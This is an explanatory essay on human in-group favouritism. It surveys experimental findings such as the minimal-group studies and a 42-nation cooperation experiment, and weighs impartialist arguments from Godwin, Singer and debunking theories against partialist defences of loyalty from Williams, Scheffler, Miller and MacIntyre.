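# Whether to eliminate or channel the human tendency to favour one's own group

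## What in-group favouritism is and how strong it is

In-group favouritism is the tendency to cooperate with, trust or help members of one's own group more than outsiders. Psychologists call the people someone counts as "us" the in-group and those they count as "them" the out-group. The group can be a family, a nation, a religion, a football club, or people who share only a label that an experimenter gave them a few minutes earlier. Researchers have found the tendency in almost every country they have studied, and it is usually modest.

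Sotala (2017), in the post *Anti-tribalism and positive mental health as high-value cause areas*, argued that tribalism is one of humanity's biggest problems and that even small reductions in it would greatly improve well-being. By tribalism Sotala meant the habit of judging arguments and actions by who makes them and which group they seem to support. Sotala drew on the psychologist Joshua Greene, who holds that tribalism exists to coordinate attack and defence against other groups. Sotala proposed improving mental health, reasoning that people turn on outsiders when they feel threatened, and that happier and more resilient people would feel threatened less often.

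A commenter in the LessWrong thread under the post disagreed, arguing that tightly knit groups such as armies and religious orders are unusually good at reaching their goals, and that rivals can take help from a group without such loyalty and give nothing back. The commenter added that mental health depends on strong social ties, which often come from tightly knit communities, and that it would be better to "redirect tribalist impulses towards positive ends". Sotala answered that bonding within a group is valuable but might be possible without the aggression. Sotala had belonged to several groups with strong bonds and little hostility, apparently because the outsiders posed no threat. The commenter also cited the moon landing, which the United States achieved in order to beat the Soviet Union, and the atomic bomb. Sotala replied that the moon landing's value was mostly symbolic and that the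 bomb was a project for hurting the out-group.

By the end, Sotala suspected that he and the commenter hardly disagreed, since one of them used "tribalism" for only the bad part and the other for the whole. But they still differed on whether the bad part can be removed, because the commenter thought that rivalry supplies much of the drive. Another participant doubted that anyone could reduce tribalism soon, because messages of safety compete with messages from people who recruit by making others feel more threatened.

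### What "tribalism" can mean

The word covers things that can occur separately. People can divide the world into "us" and "them" and still treat both alike. If they help insiders more but wish outsiders no harm, that is in-group favouritism alone. Out-group hostility is a willingness to harm outsiders, not just to help them less. Researchers use the term parochial altruism for the combination of sacrifice for one's own group and hostility to other groups, as when a soldier risks death to kill the enemy. Sotala's definition describes the division into groups, Greene's explanation concerns the hostility, and the commenter was mostly defending the favouritism.

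General helpfulness is also distinct from favouritism. A person can be generous to everyone but more generous to insiders, or stingy with everyone and unbiased. Hannes Rusch, Isabel Thielmann and their colleagues built an instrument that measures the two traits separately and tested it in five studies on more than 1,100 people, including football fans and party supporters, according to the Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025).

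### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the evidence comes from one game. Two people each decide whether to pay a cost *c* in order to give the other a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Paying is cooperating, and refusing is defecting. The first player's result depends on both choices:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player cooperates | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
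| First player defects | *b* | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player saves *c* by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore end up with 0, although each would have had *b* − *c* if both had cooperated.

Suppose people in this game cooperate with members of their own group with probability *p* and with outsiders with a lower probability *q*. Two members of the same group who meet can each expect (*b* − *c*)*p*, while two people from different groups can each expect (*b* − *c*)*q*. Favouritism therefore lowers each person's expected payoff by (*b* − *c*)(*p* − *q*) in every meeting between groups, and nobody else in the game gains what they lose.

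One way to avoid that loss is universal cooperation, which means cooperating with everyone, whatever their group and whatever they do in return. Its weakness is the −*c* in the table. Conditional cooperation means cooperating with those who cooperate, which requires judging who does, person by person or group by group. The commenter on LessWrong defined tribalism as the opposite of conditional cooperation, with people cooperating more with insiders and defecting more against outsiders regardless of what either has done before.

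Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma withholds a benefit from the other player but takes nothing from them. Experiments that use the game can therefore measure favouritism well, but they can hardly measure hostility.

### Groups without a history

Members of real groups might stick together because of quarrels, shared interests or reputations. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to study groups without any of these. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) asked boys of 14 and 15 to estimate the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and then privately told each boy which group he belonged to. The boys supposed that their answers had decided it, but the researchers had assigned them at random, as *Minimal Group Effect* by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas recounts. No boy knew who else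 was in his group, and none had an old grudge or a personal gain to act on. Each had only a label, which is about the barest group marker there could be (a group marker is a visible sign of membership, such as a dialect or a style of dress).

Each boy then divided money between two other boys, never including himself, by picking one column from a printed chart. For example, the columns might run from 7 points for a member of his own group (the insider) and 1 for an outsider, through 13 for each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last column gives the most to the insider and to the two boys combined. The first gives the insider 12 fewer points, and the only reason to choose it is that he gets more than the outsider.

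The boys favoured their own group. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) reviewed these and later experiments and reported that participants cared more about the difference between the groups than about the largest gain for their own, and gave up money to stay ahead. Fairness also strongly influenced their choices. The bias appeared even when the experimenters told people that they had been assigned to groups by chance. In another experiment, participants kept relatively less for themselves when sharing with an anonymous member of their own group than with an anonymous outsider. Tajfel and Turner proposed that people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others.

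Critics objected that the participants had done what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in interviews after the sessions, participants showed no common idea of the proper way to behave, and only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis. They also asked why, if a mere hint about groups is enough to produce competition, it does not as easily produce fairness or a joint effort to get the most money out of the experimenters. This is a good reply, but participants may still have brought to the laboratory a rule about how group members behave, and applied it. Pechar and Kranton (2017) give that possibility some support in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, a review of the experiments since 1970. They found that reminders of norms were among the most reliable influences on the bias. Reminders of loyalty or competition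 raised it, and reminders of equality lowered it.

Most of those experiments used white, middle-class university students in rich countries. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, applied the method to 1,850 people in 20 countries. They formed groups using a colour-identification task, had each participant compete with an outsider for a bonus, and then asked participants to make a series of choices between keeping a little more money and giving it up so that another player gained. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied widely. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player was an insider. At that ratio, someone with a 20 percent chance of being generous to an outsider would have a 53 percent chance of being generous to an insider. The effect is large, probably in part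 because of the competition beforehand. Generous participants also discriminated more than selfish ones, who gave little to anybody.

### The average effect

Results vary so much between experiments that a pooled figure is a better guide than any single one. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 experiments in which people could give up something to benefit others. It found a bias of *d* = 0.32, where *d* is the gap between the average treatment of insiders and outsiders divided by the spread of individual behaviour. If both sets of choices follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen act towards an insider is more generous than one towards an outsider about 59 times in 100, where 50 would mean no bias.

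The size of the effect depends on the game. In dictator games, where one person divides the money and the other has no say, *d* was 0.19. In social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, it was 0.42. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) distinguishes caring more about insiders from expecting them to behave better, which offers a likely reason for the difference. A dictator doesn't need to guess what the other person will do, so expectations matter little there, whereas they matter a lot in a dilemma. If so, a good part of the bias comes from expectations about who will cooperate, and evidence about outsiders' behaviour could change it. The rest comes from caring more about insiders, which such evidence would not change.

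Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the discrimination came from favouring insiders rather than putting outsiders down. This doesn't quite fit Tajfel's experiments, in which boys gave up some of their own group's gains to keep outsiders behind. Tajfel's charts let the boys make that trade, which most cooperation games do not.

### Favouring compatriots in 42 nations

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment on favouritism towards one's own nation, run in December 2018 with 18,411 people. Each participant received 10 units of money and could pass any number of them to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever a player passed on, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. Two players who keep everything end with 10 units each, and two who give everything end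 with 20 each. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends with 0 and the other with 30. Each participant made twelve such decisions, each with a different partner, who was a compatriot, a foreigner, or someone whose nationality the experimenters did not reveal.

People gave more to compatriots, with an average effect of *d* = 0.22, smaller than in the pooled experiments. The effect was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. Estimates ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with 0.17 in the United Kingdom and 0.23 in the United States, but some of that range is due to chance because samples were about 400 people per nation. Individuals differed far more than nations did. The standard deviation of the bias was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so only about 1 percent of the variance was between nations. Some of the spread within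 nations is surely noise, since each person made only a dozen decisions. Even so, nationality predicts very little about how strongly a person favours compatriots.

Most participants played for imaginary money, but the researchers paid a random part of the sample in Brazil, India and Poland real money and found the same bias. People gave more when they expected their choices to appear on a public website, but they favoured compatriots just as much in private, which counts against the idea that they do so only to earn a good reputation at home. They did expect more from compatriots, and those expectations were correlated with the bias.

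Romano and colleagues attributed the result to a wish to benefit compatriots rather than to disadvantage foreigners, though they warned that the prisoner's dilemma is poorly suited to detecting a wish to harm. They also found that nations differed more in impersonal cooperation, which is cooperation with strangers one knows nothing about, than in favouritism. People in one nation can therefore be more generous to strangers in general than people elsewhere and still favour their compatriots just as much.

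### How people divide money between others

In the prisoner's dilemma a participant's own money is at stake. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, removed self-interest by asking people to divide an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between two other people with the same standard of living. They surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, which uses nationally representative samples. One recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, fellow believer or member of the same ethnic group, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In a further question, the recipients were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

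On average, respondents gave the insider about 63 percent of the money, which corresponds to counting the insider's welfare roughly 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's. This conversion uses the standard assumption that the value of money to a recipient grows with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less the more the recipient already has. Under that assumption, if a person gives weight α<sub>G</sub> to the insider's welfare and α<sub>S</sub> to the stranger's, the best share for the insider is α<sub>G</sub> / (α<sub>G</sub> + α<sub>S</sub>). Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries.

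People varied widely around the average. Half of all decisions were equal splits. About 27 percent of respondents split the money equally between insider and stranger, and 6 percent always gave the insider everything. Country mattered more here than in the experiment of Romano and colleagues. People in China, India and Israel passed only about 26 percent to the more distant person, while Ethiopians passed 46 percent. But country explained only 8.4 percent of the variation between individuals, and people in rich countries split the money no more evenly than people in poor ones.

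Interviewers instead asked half of the respondents to do what they thought was morally right, and this changed the insider's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Many people who favour insiders, then, think that doing so is right.

In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchene criticise the earlier American survey on which these questions build. They argue that respondents who give a compatriot more may be trying to equalise what the money will buy, and that respondents who must imagine a foreigner with the same income may not consider the poorest countries. Both points weaken the comparison of compatriots with foreigners, but they have little bearing on the comparison of a relative with a stranger from the same country, where the bias was also clear.

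Some real groups show no bias on average. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, a study of a mentoring programme, 68 percent of participants made the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma whether their partner came from their own centre or another. Another 16 percent favoured insiders and 16 percent favoured outsiders. People also do not always think better of their own group. *Macro-Economic Inequality and National Stereotypes in 45 Non-Western Countries* describes a survey of 12,339 people who on average rated Western Europeans as more competent, though less warm, than people from their own country.

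The three main answers to in-group bias are to eliminate it, to limit it, or to widen the group it favours. Those who would eliminate it usually hold impartialism, the view that everyone's interests count equally whatever their group, and see a preference for insiders as a mistake to correct. Those who would limit it hold partialism, the view that some relationships give people moral reasons to favour their members, but they ask that loyalty stop short of wronging outsiders. Those who would widen the group leave the impulse in place and try to build a common identity that includes former outsiders.

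## The case for eliminating it

Eliminating in-group favouritism could mean getting people to stop feeling closer to insiders, to stop acting on that feeling, or to stop treating it as a moral reason. A person can do one of these without the others. A judge can love her brother and still refuse to hear his case, and a father can favour his daughter in everything while believing that she matters no more than any other child. Few writers want people to do all three.

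Many who reject tribalism ask for much less than impartialists do. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, calls a society closed when it cares mainly about its own members, stands ready to defend itself and its beliefs against perceived threats, and holds those beliefs rigidly and somewhat irrationally. Most football fans, however loyal, are not closed in this sense, because a Manchester United supporter will still help a Liverpool fan who has collapsed in the street. Impartialists deny that "she is one of us" is in itself any reason to help her rather than someone else, though they may accept that people will always feel drawn to their own group and that some loyal habits do good.

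### Godwin's fire

The English philosopher William Godwin gave impartialism its best-known example in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). A palace is on fire, and there is time to save only one of two people inside. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Télémaque*, a book that Godwin expected to make thousands of readers wiser and happier. The other is Fénelon's chambermaid. Godwin held that one should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid is one's own wife or mother, and asked what magic the word "my" could contain that would change the answer. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

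1. An outcome is better or worse according to how well people's lives go in it.
2. One ought to bring about the better outcome.
3. The fact that the chambermaid is my mother hardly alters how much good each rescue would do. (It adds my grief, but that is one person's grief.)
4. So it does not alter whom I ought to save.

Partialists usually reject the claim that one ought always to bring about the better outcome. They think a son owes his mother something he does not owe Fénelon's readers, however many there are, and Godwin's example gives them no independent reason to change their minds. But if the argument does work against favouring a mother, it works more easily against favouring a compatriot or fellow believer, whose claim is weaker. The argument also does not depend on Godwin ranking the two people by usefulness. An impartialist could give the archbishop and the chambermaid equal claims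 and toss a coin, but could not skip the toss because the chambermaid was a relative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* describes Godwin's position as a strong form of first-order impartiality, in which the impartial standard governs each choice directly and not only the general rules by which people live. Godwin later softened it. According to Thomas's *William Godwin* (2019), the second edition of *Political Justice* conceded that the right answer is much harder to find than he had suggested, and that reasoning moves nobody to act unless they care about the outcome. Godwin also listed three errors in the book, including its unqualified condemnation of the private affections. The attacks on him continued, and in 1801, in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, he was still complaining of a "flood of ribaldry, invective and intolerance".

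### Reasoning past the group

Godwin mostly assumed that relationships carry no weight of their own. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer tried to show how people who start out loyal to their group could reason their way to the same view. He supposed that evolution gave humans some concern for their relatives, for those who return favours and for their own small group. Once people can talk, he argued, they have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" will not persuade anyone else. They have to offer reasons that others could accept, and so have to treat their own interests as one set among many. "Because they are ours" fails in the same way when someone later asks why the group's interests should count for more than those of outsiders. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, since a person who steps on cannot easily get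 off halfway. He thought it extended concern beyond the tribe, the nation and the race to every being that can feel pleasure and pain, including most animals.

The step from concern for one's group to concern for all humanity is harder than Singer made it look. Kenyans and Danes could both accept the rule "everyone may favour their own group" without contradiction. Singer's reasoning works against a Dane who tells Kenyans that Danes matter more than Kenyans, but not against one who says only that Danes matter more to him. To defeat that second position, Singer has to show that all basic moral reasons come from interests and none from relationships. If he can, impartialists may still approve of some loyalty, for example as a division of labour in which each group looks after its own, but only because this is good for everyone.

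### The debunking argument

Partialists tend to rest their case on intuition, because it seems obvious that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. The debunking argument, whose form Kahane (2011) set out in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, is meant to undermine that support. Its causal premise is that people hold a moral belief because they have a certain intuition, and that evolution explains the intuition. Its epistemic premise is that evolution does not track moral truth, because it favours whatever helps genes to spread, right or wrong. It follows that the intuition does not justify the belief. Someone who learned that they had chosen a belief by flipping a coin would likewise have to give it up or find other grounds for it. The belief could still be true, as the coin might have landed on the right answer.

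The causal premise is plausible for partiality. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) starts from David Hume's observation that people love their children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, and strangers least. Biologists can now explain this pattern, which Hume could not. People share more genes with their children than with their cousins, and genes that produce love in roughly those proportions spread at the expense of genes that do not. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) lists the belief that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers among the judgements that people make across times and cultures, then considers the reverse of each. Creatures who thought they owed more to strangers than to their own children would have left few descendants, and hardly anyone thinks so. Charles Darwin made a similar point in 1871, writing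 that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Singer argued that evolution does not explain impartial concern in the same way. Early humans competed mostly with other humans, and selection between whole species is too slow and rare to produce a fondness for humanity as such. Singer therefore classed the belief that everyone's good counts equally separately, as a rational intuition. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had counted it among a few moral axioms that are evident to reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, used the same contrast against egoism, the view that each person has reason to pursue only their own good. Sidgwick had despaired of choosing between egoism and universal benevolence, but they argued for benevolence.

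Singer also relied on brain scans by Joshua Greene. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley and save the five. Greene found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered acts like pushing, and the minority who approved of such acts took longer to answer. Singer concluded that the reluctance to push is an evolved reaction to close-range violence and has no moral significance. The evidence weakened when McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed Greene's data and found that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the act. Even if the evidence had held up, it would have shown only which reactions are emotional, and Singer needed a further argument that emotional reactions mislead.

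### Where the debunking stops

Greene applied the argument to distant strangers. If people feel little for starving children far away only because their ancestors never met anyone far away, Greene doubted that they could know this and still call their neglect justified. Kahane answered that an egoist can argue the same way: people feel for others at all only through an accident of evolution, so they have no reason to sacrifice anything for them. Discomfort about neglecting distant children gives people a reason to treat near and far alike, but they could do so by caring about neither.

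Singer's distinction between evolved partiality and reasoned impartiality does not obviously help, since impartial concern may simply be partial concern extended to more people. Kahane compared this extension to the case of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. Someone tells him that his grass is nothing special, so if he counts any, he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Similarly, if evolution discredits the concern for relatives from which the reasoning began, extending that concern to everyone does not make it justified.

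Kahane raised a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). People cannot apply the principle that everyone's good counts equally until they know what is good for people. The usual account of what is good begins with the claim that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a plainer evolutionary explanation. As Street had pointed out, an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief in special duties to one's family, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Impartialists would then have a duty to promote everyone's good equally but could no longer identify what that good is. They might reply that careful reflection independently supports the belief that pain is bad, but partialists say the same about loyalty to their children.

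Both premises also matter only to people who believe in moral truths independent of human attitudes, since otherwise there is no such truth for evolution to miss. Street used the argument to reject that belief. If values depend on what people care about on reflection, the fact that evolution produced family love is no objection to it. For the same reason, Kahane noted, Singer's argument gave no cause for worry to critics of utilitarianism who rejected objective values, such as Bernard Williams.

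Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the original debate, has since moved some way towards the impartialists. In a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) considers two options that are alike except that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier option. If the options differ only in whether he or an innocent stranger gets the larger benefit, he now suspects that his inclination to choose himself is the kind of thing evolution would produce whether or not it was justified. He also imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away happiness for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to themselves, and the first group seems to him less rational.

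This is a better argument for impartial concern than the debunking argument, because it does not depend on where anyone's beliefs came from, but it supports less than Godwin wanted. Crisp's principle holds only when other things are equal, which leaves open whether being someone's mother is a relevant difference. He suspects that the vast majority of rational people would find it self-evident that we owe more to our own children, which Sidgwick denied. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had cited Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers as converging on universal benevolence, and Crisp replies that those traditions mostly tie benevolence to roles or reciprocity. Because so many equally competent philosophers disagree, he recommends suspending judgement.

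### Whether people could do it

Even if impartialists are right, people might be unable to live by their view. Some conservatives argue that natural selection equipped humans to care for relatives and cooperators, and that a morality that requires much more will collapse. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell (2018) reply that selection may have produced a flexible response, not a fixed one. They compare it to that of some water fleas, which grow spines and a helmet only when they develop in water containing chemical traces of predators, because armour uses energy and slows them down. Buchanan and Powell suggest that moral concern similarly narrows when people grow up with signs that outsiders threaten them with attack, exploitation, disease or competition for scarce resources, and can widen in safe conditions. They add that the response varies by degree,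 and that people can learn of a threat by hearsay, which makes false alarms likely.

Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good because they expect it to become common and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of early human life. They predict that it will shrink if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have returned, and that powerful people who stand to gain may encourage that belief.

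The theory explains how hostility could come and go without any change in human genes. Groups that could only fight their neighbours would have missed the chance to trade, form alliances and find spouses among them, so a flexible response would have been an advantage. The direct evidence is weaker. Buchanan and Powell point out that chimpanzees, whose food is scarce and scattered, raid and kill their neighbours, while bonobos, with abundant food, are fairly peaceful. But they think bonobos became peaceful through genetic change after the two species separated, whereas their theory requires that people respond within a lifetime or a few generations.

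Surveys of favouritism do not fit the simple theory that safety and plenty make people favour their own group less. Cappelen and colleagues found people in rich countries no more even-handed than people in poor ones. Buchanan and Powell have an answer, since they regard favouritism as older and less variable than antagonism towards outsiders, and are mainly concerned with whether people grant outsiders moral standing. If they are right, safety and plenty could reduce hostility a good deal but might barely change ordinary favouritism.

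Buchanan has used the theory to argue against the idea that humans are tribal by nature. In *Our Moral Fate*, an interview with Laughlin, he said that people will always tend to divide the world into "us" and "them" and to think their own side superior. He denied that harmful forms of tribalism follow from this tendency, and described tribalism as largely a social construction that people can dismantle. He suggested political reforms that reward compromise: proportional representation, more than two parties, and two-thirds majorities for important laws. He admitted that he did not know how a tribal society could cooperate enough to adopt them.

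Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, thinks Buchanan and Powell's theory has a fundamental problem, because it implies that the poor and violent societies that most need wider moral concern are the least able to develop it. He would rely instead on institutions that secure cooperation whatever people feel, and on changing attitudes such as disgust towards particular groups, which he thinks are easier to change than empathy. Defenders of loyalty add that periods of plenty end, and that close-knit groups with high birth rates may outnumber everyone else before then.

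Buchanan and Powell also sketch a possible history that would be a problem for Singer. If the earliest humans lived in tiny family groups and rarely met anyone but relatives, a tendency to help any human could have spread. Discrimination would have come later, through culture, as groups grew and came into conflict. Buchanan and Powell think the ancestors of humans probably lived in larger groups. But if this history were true, evolution would explain some of the appeal of universal concern, and impartialists could no longer claim that only their opponents' intuitions have a suspect origin.

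### Changing the bias biologically

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology suits small groups with simple tools. People care most about those near to them and about the near future, and feel little responsibility for harm that they merely allow or that they cause together with millions of others. Modern technology allows people with these limits to do enormous damage, and perhaps to end worthwhile human life. Because moral teaching has improved people only slowly, Persson and Savulescu call for supplementing it with research into drugs and genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Their evidence that such traits have a biological basis includes a study of Swedish twins, in which genetic differences accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation in how people responded to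 unfair offers in a bargaining game.

The proposal targets the feeling itself, which most impartialists leave alone, but it would work mainly by adding concern for strangers, not by removing love of family. The philosopher John Harris objected that people who could not choose badly would deserve no credit for choosing well. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are already kind by temperament are no less free than others. They concede a practical difficulty that is harder to answer. The people who would have to develop these treatments and use them wisely are the same people the treatments are meant to improve.

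For a while the hormone oxytocin, which plays a part in childbirth, nursing and bonding, seemed a promising candidate. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a trust game. One player could send up to 12 units of money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger then decided how much to return. Of the 29 senders given oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

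Later experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans* (2010), De Dreu, Greer and colleagues put men into groups of three and gave each man 10 euros. He could keep it, put it into a pool that paid every member of his group 50 cents per euro, or put it into a pool that paid his group the same but also took 50 cents per euro from every member of a rival group. Men who had taken oxytocin gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. In *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu and colleagues gave Dutch men dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save several. Men who had taken oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with a German or Arab name. Among men who had taken a placebo, the name made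 no clear difference.

Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that oxytocin's effects depend on group membership, and conclude that people would also need reasoning that undermines race and class as grounds for treating others differently. But oxytocin may not have even these limited effects. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) pooled attempts to repeat the finding that oxytocin increases trust, and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 participants, following a plan published in advance, and found no effect on trust under the original conditions. Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) reanalysed eight oxytocin studies from their own laboratory, with 453 participants, and also found an average effect close to zero. Most of their null results had gone unpublished.

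None of these checks directly tested the bias towards insiders, so De Dreu's findings could still be right, though they come from small samples and the same method. If they are right, oxytocin would deepen the bias that Persson and Savulescu want to weaken; otherwise, the spray may do very little. Other treatments might work better, but nobody has yet shown that any drug reliably makes people less partial to their own group.

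### One thought too many

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought impartialism was wrong about morality even if people could live by it. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some philosophers would excuse him for choosing her on the ground that morality permits husbands to do so in such situations. Williams replied that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she was his wife. Williams also argued that deep attachments to particular people give a life its substance, and that without them a person would have no reason to care about anything, including impartial morality.

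Impartialists answer that a good person need not deliberate impartially. They distinguish what makes an act right from what a person should think about when acting, much as a golfer who wants a low score does better to think about the ball. Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), described a husband who loves his wife directly, without calculating, but who would change his way of life if he came to believe that it did more harm than good. Singer draws on Sidgwick's related distinction between the usefulness of an act and the usefulness of praising it. It may be right to push the stranger off the footbridge but unwise to praise the kind of person who could do it, since that person may push people on other occasions. By the same reasoning, an impartialist can praise the husband who saves his wife without a thought, even when saving the stranger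 would have done more good.

On this reply, the husband need not calculate before saving his wife from the burning building, but part of Williams's objection survives. Railton's account still holds the husband's love to an impartial standard, and he would have to reconsider that love if it failed to meet the standard. Williams's defenders think the marriage itself gives him a reason to save her, which needs no impartial justification. Impartialists think a reason that could justify letting a larger number of strangers die ought to have one.

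Whichever of them is right about marriage, the example may not carry over to larger groups. A husband and wife share a history, make promises and depend on each other. The boys in Tajfel's experiments shared only a label, and favoured each other anyway. If a man saved one stranger instead of another because they had both preferred Klee to Kandinsky, most people would think he needed a better reason. A partialist who uses Williams's point to defend nations or religions has to show that belonging to one involves the kind of relationship that gives the husband his reason.

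## The case for keeping loyalty within limits

Partialists who defend loyalty to a nation or a religion have to show that a relationship can itself be a reason to favour someone, and that members of a large group have such a relationship even though most of them never meet. Hardly anyone defends loyalty without limits, so partialists also have to say where it should stop.

### Relationships as reasons

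The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler defended the first claim in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997). He argued that a woman who values a friendship for its own sake sees her friend's needs as giving her reasons to act that a stranger's equal needs do not. If she saw no such reasons, it would be odd to say that she valued the friendship and not just what she got out of it. So if nobody ever had special reasons to help their friends, nobody would ever be right to value a friendship for its own sake. Scheffler thought people plainly are right to do so, and concluded that some relationships create special responsibilities.

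Scheffler held that responsibilities to particular people come from relationships that a person has good reason to value, whether or not she does value them. A father who doesn't care about his child still owes the child care, and a woman's devotion to a man who beats her does not mean she owes him loyalty. Scheffler also counted shared membership of a socially recognised group as a relationship, even between people who have never met, so his account can include nations and religions.

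Scheffler considered two objections to the idea that relationships create special responsibilities. The voluntarist objection is that these responsibilities are burdens, and that it is unfair to impose them on people who never agreed to them, as most people never agreed to belong to their family or nation. Scheffler replied that nobody chooses all the terms of their social life, and that people's relationships shape them whether they like it or not. The distributive objection is that special responsibilities are unfair to outsiders. Suppose that two of three neighbours become close friends. Each gains both the friendship and a stronger claim on the other's help, while the third neighbour gains neither and now comes last when either friend has help to give. If the friends are rich and she is poor, their loyalty makes the inequality worse. Scheffler did not think partialists could dismiss this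 objection. It matters most for nations, because the citizens of rich countries mostly owe their national duties to other people in rich countries.

The British political theorist David Miller took up the second claim in *On Nationality* (1995). He defined a nation as a community of people who believe that they belong together, share a history and a homeland, act together, and have a public culture of their own. Members believe they have obligations to one another, and their public culture determines what these are. In one country they may include free medical care, and in another little beyond defence. Miller also argued that nationality supports things that impartialists value. Taxpayers more readily accept redistribution to people they will never meet, and losing parties more readily accept election results, when they trust the others to do the same in turn. He thought that shared nationality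 was the main source of this trust in large modern states. The experiment by Romano and colleagues in 42 nations gives this view only limited support, since nations differed much more in how people treated strangers in general than in how strongly they favoured compatriots. A high level of trust does not seem to require an unusually strong preference for compatriots.

Robert Goodin had offered an impartialist explanation of the same duties in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He argued that everyone has duties to everyone, and that states are a way of sharing out the work, much as a hospital assigns patients to doctors. A doctor does more for her own patients, but she doesn't think they matter more than other people's, and if a patient has no doctor, somebody must take him on. Goodin drew the same conclusion about refugees whom no state looks after. Miller objected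 that a system designed for this purpose would hardly assign the poorest people in the world to the poorest governments. He meant this as a reason to think national duties have some other source, but an impartialist can agree with the observation and conclude that the system needs changing.

### Learning morality somewhere

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre went further than Scheffler or Miller, arguing in the lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984) that people could not be moral at all without loyalty to a particular community. Children learn honesty, courage and fairness only in the form that some community gives them, and that community justifies its rules by the goods of its own shared life. Because people are weak, they stay moral only while those around them expect it and correct them. On this view, someone who cut himself off from every community would lose his grip on moral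 standards, so a person cannot stand outside his community and let impartial judgement decide whether to be loyal to it.

One reply is that where people learn something does not settle how far it applies. Children learn arithmetic in a particular classroom, but it also holds elsewhere. Many communities also teach that strangers have claims, so a person loyal to what she learned may have to help outsiders. MacIntyre's claim that people need others to keep them moral is more plausible, but those others are usually a family, a school, a congregation or a town. He later thought that the modern state could not play this part, and compared being asked to die for it to being asked to die for the telephone company.

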